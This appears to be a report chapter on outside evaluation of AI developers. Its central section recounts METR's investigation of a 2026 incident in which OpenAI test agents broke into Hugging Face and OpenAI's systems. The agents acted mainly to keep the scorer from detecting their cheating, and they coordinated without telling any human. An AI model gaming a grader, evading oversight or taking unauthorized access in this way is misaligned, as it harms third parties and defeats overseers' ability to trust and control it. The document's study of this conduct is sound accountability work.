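In 2025, Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published this advice in the report that accompanied the model, and said it had largely fixed the problem Apollo found in the released version. Anthropic itself decided whether the fix was good enough.

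Government institutes don't depend on donors, and they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons that nonprofits lack. But the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 for access to major models before and after release.

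The American institute also planned to rely partly on a commercial evaluator. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a scheme in which developers would have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute, so they could withhold bad ones. Scale also sold training data to AI developers, which gave it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

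### The two reports on the Hugging Face break-in

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published its own report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs, so the company's account can be compared with an outside one. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of the investigation. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI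 chose the dates to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and asked for the question about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

They also agreed that METR would not examine some important questions: how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company had investigated, and whether its planned fixes would help. METR had published a proposal for such investigations the day before the agreement. According to The Decoder, the proposal included tracing misbehaviour to its causes in training, and METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

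OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, the records of what individual agents did and thought, and then about 200 more when the investigators asked. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing data because assembling a complete set would take much longer, but it invited them back.

On the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages that the agents had sent each other and tried to identify which agent wrote each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of these to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100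 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and probably the agent behind six more.

From this, METR concluded that its transcripts included the agents behind "well over 95%" of the activity on the agents' main message board. That claim is slightly too strong, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%, but the data were clearly much better than before. If the investigators had published after the first visit, they would have described the attack from less than a third of the evidence, which the company under investigation had selected. They had no right to the rest, and got it because they kept asking and OpenAI cooperated.

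### Where the accounts differ

The main disagreement is about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that they were looking for answers to the test they were taking. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could keep it from detecting that they had cheated.

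In its technical report, OpenAI still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. However, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, calls looking up solutions a primary driver and adds that most agents already had the right answer and that worries about the scorer often led them to continue.

METR's numbers are also consistent with both accounts. An AI system sorted the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour: 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for around 60, and the solutions or records for roughly 30. METR had no time to check this sorting carefully. The two accounts therefore differ mostly in emphasis, but the emphasis affects what one would do next, because hiding the answers better would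 not stop an agent that already has them.

The outside report added that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but very few considered telling a human, and the investigators found none that tried. OpenAI had less reason to emphasise these findings.

OpenAI's report covers management failures that METR had agreed not to investigate. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI discovered a serious compromise of its own systems on 5 July and resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. It did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

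OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these dates, and it admits that some early signals could have led to a faster response. But no outsider with access has confirmed that the list is complete. METR's remit also did not cover the warnings that staff reportedly gave executives months earlier.

Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt the company gave the agents. METR describes the instructions but does not reproduce them either. She also found OpenAI's report less technical than the one Hugging Face had released in July, which included code and evidence from its own systems. Hugging Face could publish these without OpenAI's cooperation because it had its own records. An ordinary safety test has no victim with separate records, so outsiders depend much more on the company.

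### What the investigators could not check

The investigators couldn't query the internal model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI wiped an earlier message board. They had no transcripts of the agents' further break-in to OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July.

Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators checking OpenAI's models relied heavily on one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not state explicitly that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but could not be sure it would have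 noticed.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase some other passages. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

METR needs good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that this influenced its decisions on drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. METR took no money from OpenAI, but it still depends on companies inviting it back.

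Publishing a report with clearly stated limits seems a better choice for METR than refusing to take part, as long as nobody treats the report as an investigation of OpenAI itself. Some readers thought METR should have refused, because the agents had begun communicating weeks before the period it could examine. Without METR's report, though, the public would have had only OpenAI's account and Hugging Face's records, and neither could have corrected the story about the agents' motives as well as the report did.

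### Reports that arrive late

Outside evaluators often start with the company's own description of its tests, but sometimes no description is available. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests. Google told critics that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card in mid-April, and critics complained that it contained little detail.

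In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a transparency promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

Google may have kept to its own definition of a release, but an experimental model can give the public dangerous advice as easily as a finished one. A voluntary promise to report is weak if the company decides when it applies. OpenAI relied on a similar distinction when it released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced). xAI reported late, releasing Grok 4 in July and publishing its model card in August.

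### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised the same. These "embedded evaluators" would be able to watch a model's training and talk to staff instead of testing only the finished product.

The details were harder to agree on. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams.

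CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that METR may publish assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions covering customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. These terms are better than those METR had at OpenAI in August, when OpenAI could remove anything non-public.

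Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers of evaluators, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but receive less information than METR.

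Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a commercial firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't meet this standard. It may still do careful work, but if it writes a critical report, it could lose its other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract.

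Anthropic likened its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing examiners permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is much more enthusiastic and hopes other companies will follow.

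Krell is right about the numbers, but bank examiners also have legal powers. They can demand documents that a bank would rather hide, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR's six can publish what they find and hope Anthropic, its customers or a government will act on it. Anthropic could also decide not to continue the arrangement.

### From promises to legal duties

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that commits them to outside audits. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. The US Federal Trade Commission has also opened an inquiry into the industry. The commission can compel companies to hand over documents, but it enforces consumer and competition law and does not specialise in AI safety.

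Some American states have gone further:

- **California:** SB 53, which already protects some employees who report dangers, also requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report by the time they release a new one. Large developers must also say how far outside evaluators were involved. A delay like the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably now break this law, even if the company called the release experimental. But the law does not require a company to use outside evaluators at all.
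- **Illinois:** Audits become compulsory in 2028.

How well an audit requirement works depends on the auditors. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and a new field has few established standards for judging auditors' work. AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would address part of this problem by creating a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. The register would make it easier to find out who the auditors are and whether anyone has complained about them, but it can't show whether their tests are good.

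The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission does well on all five questions on paper, since it doesn't need the company's money, permission or goodwill. But it has to find enough people who can test such models, and they may prefer to work for the companies. It must also be willing to use its powers against firms that many European businesses depend on.

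### Protecting researchers who have no agreement

Most outside researchers will never work inside Anthropic, so they study the same products everyone else uses. Their research can break the terms of service, because testing a chatbot's safeguards means trying to get round them, as an attacker would. The company may close a researcher's account during the study, and she may fear a lawsuit if she publishes.

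The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise that protects good-faith research. A legal safe harbour means the company won't sue, and a technical one means it won't suspend the researcher's account. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports broad support for both among speakers at a workshop organised by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The speakers included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, criticised the usual practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

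The model for these checks is software security, where companies often promise not to sue people who report weaknesses and sometimes pay them. Chowdhury warned that AI is more complicated. A software flaw usually has a definite cause that engineers can fix, while a chatbot may give a harmful answer only occasionally and for reasons nobody understands. A company may therefore be unable to reproduce a problem that a researcher reports, even when the researcher has strong legal protection.

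Companies can reasonably object that criminals would also call themselves researchers, and that publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed helps attackers. A safe harbour can meet much of this objection by protecting only people who report a flaw to the company first, wait an agreed time before publishing, and do not harm real users or keep their data. A university or another trusted body could confirm who the researchers are, so the company would not have to choose them itself.

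Access to deployment data (records of how people use a system and how it responds) is harder to arrange. Strauss and colleagues found that both companies and universities pay little attention to AI systems in use, and they want outsiders to have more access to this data. Without it, a researcher can show in a test that a chatbot sometimes encourages a delusion, but not how often this happens to actual users.

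Giving outside researchers access to chatbot conversations raises privacy concerns. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and they did not agree to let a university read this. Anthropic withholds customer data even from METR. One compromise is for researchers to send the company a question and get back only totals, such as the share of conversations about suicide in which the chatbot suggested getting help. That protects users much better, but the company still runs the analysis, so outsiders would need some way to check its method. The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires the largest online platforms to give data to researchers vetted by a public authority.

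The other objection is security, because a company that shares an unreleased model or its internal records has to trust the evaluator's computers. METR (2026) describes its precautions, which include strict login requirements, a list of permitted software, and controls that let its researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to study. These precautions weaken the argument that outsiders can't keep secrets. But they require money and staff time that many university groups don't have, so companies that insist on them will mostly work with a few established evaluators.
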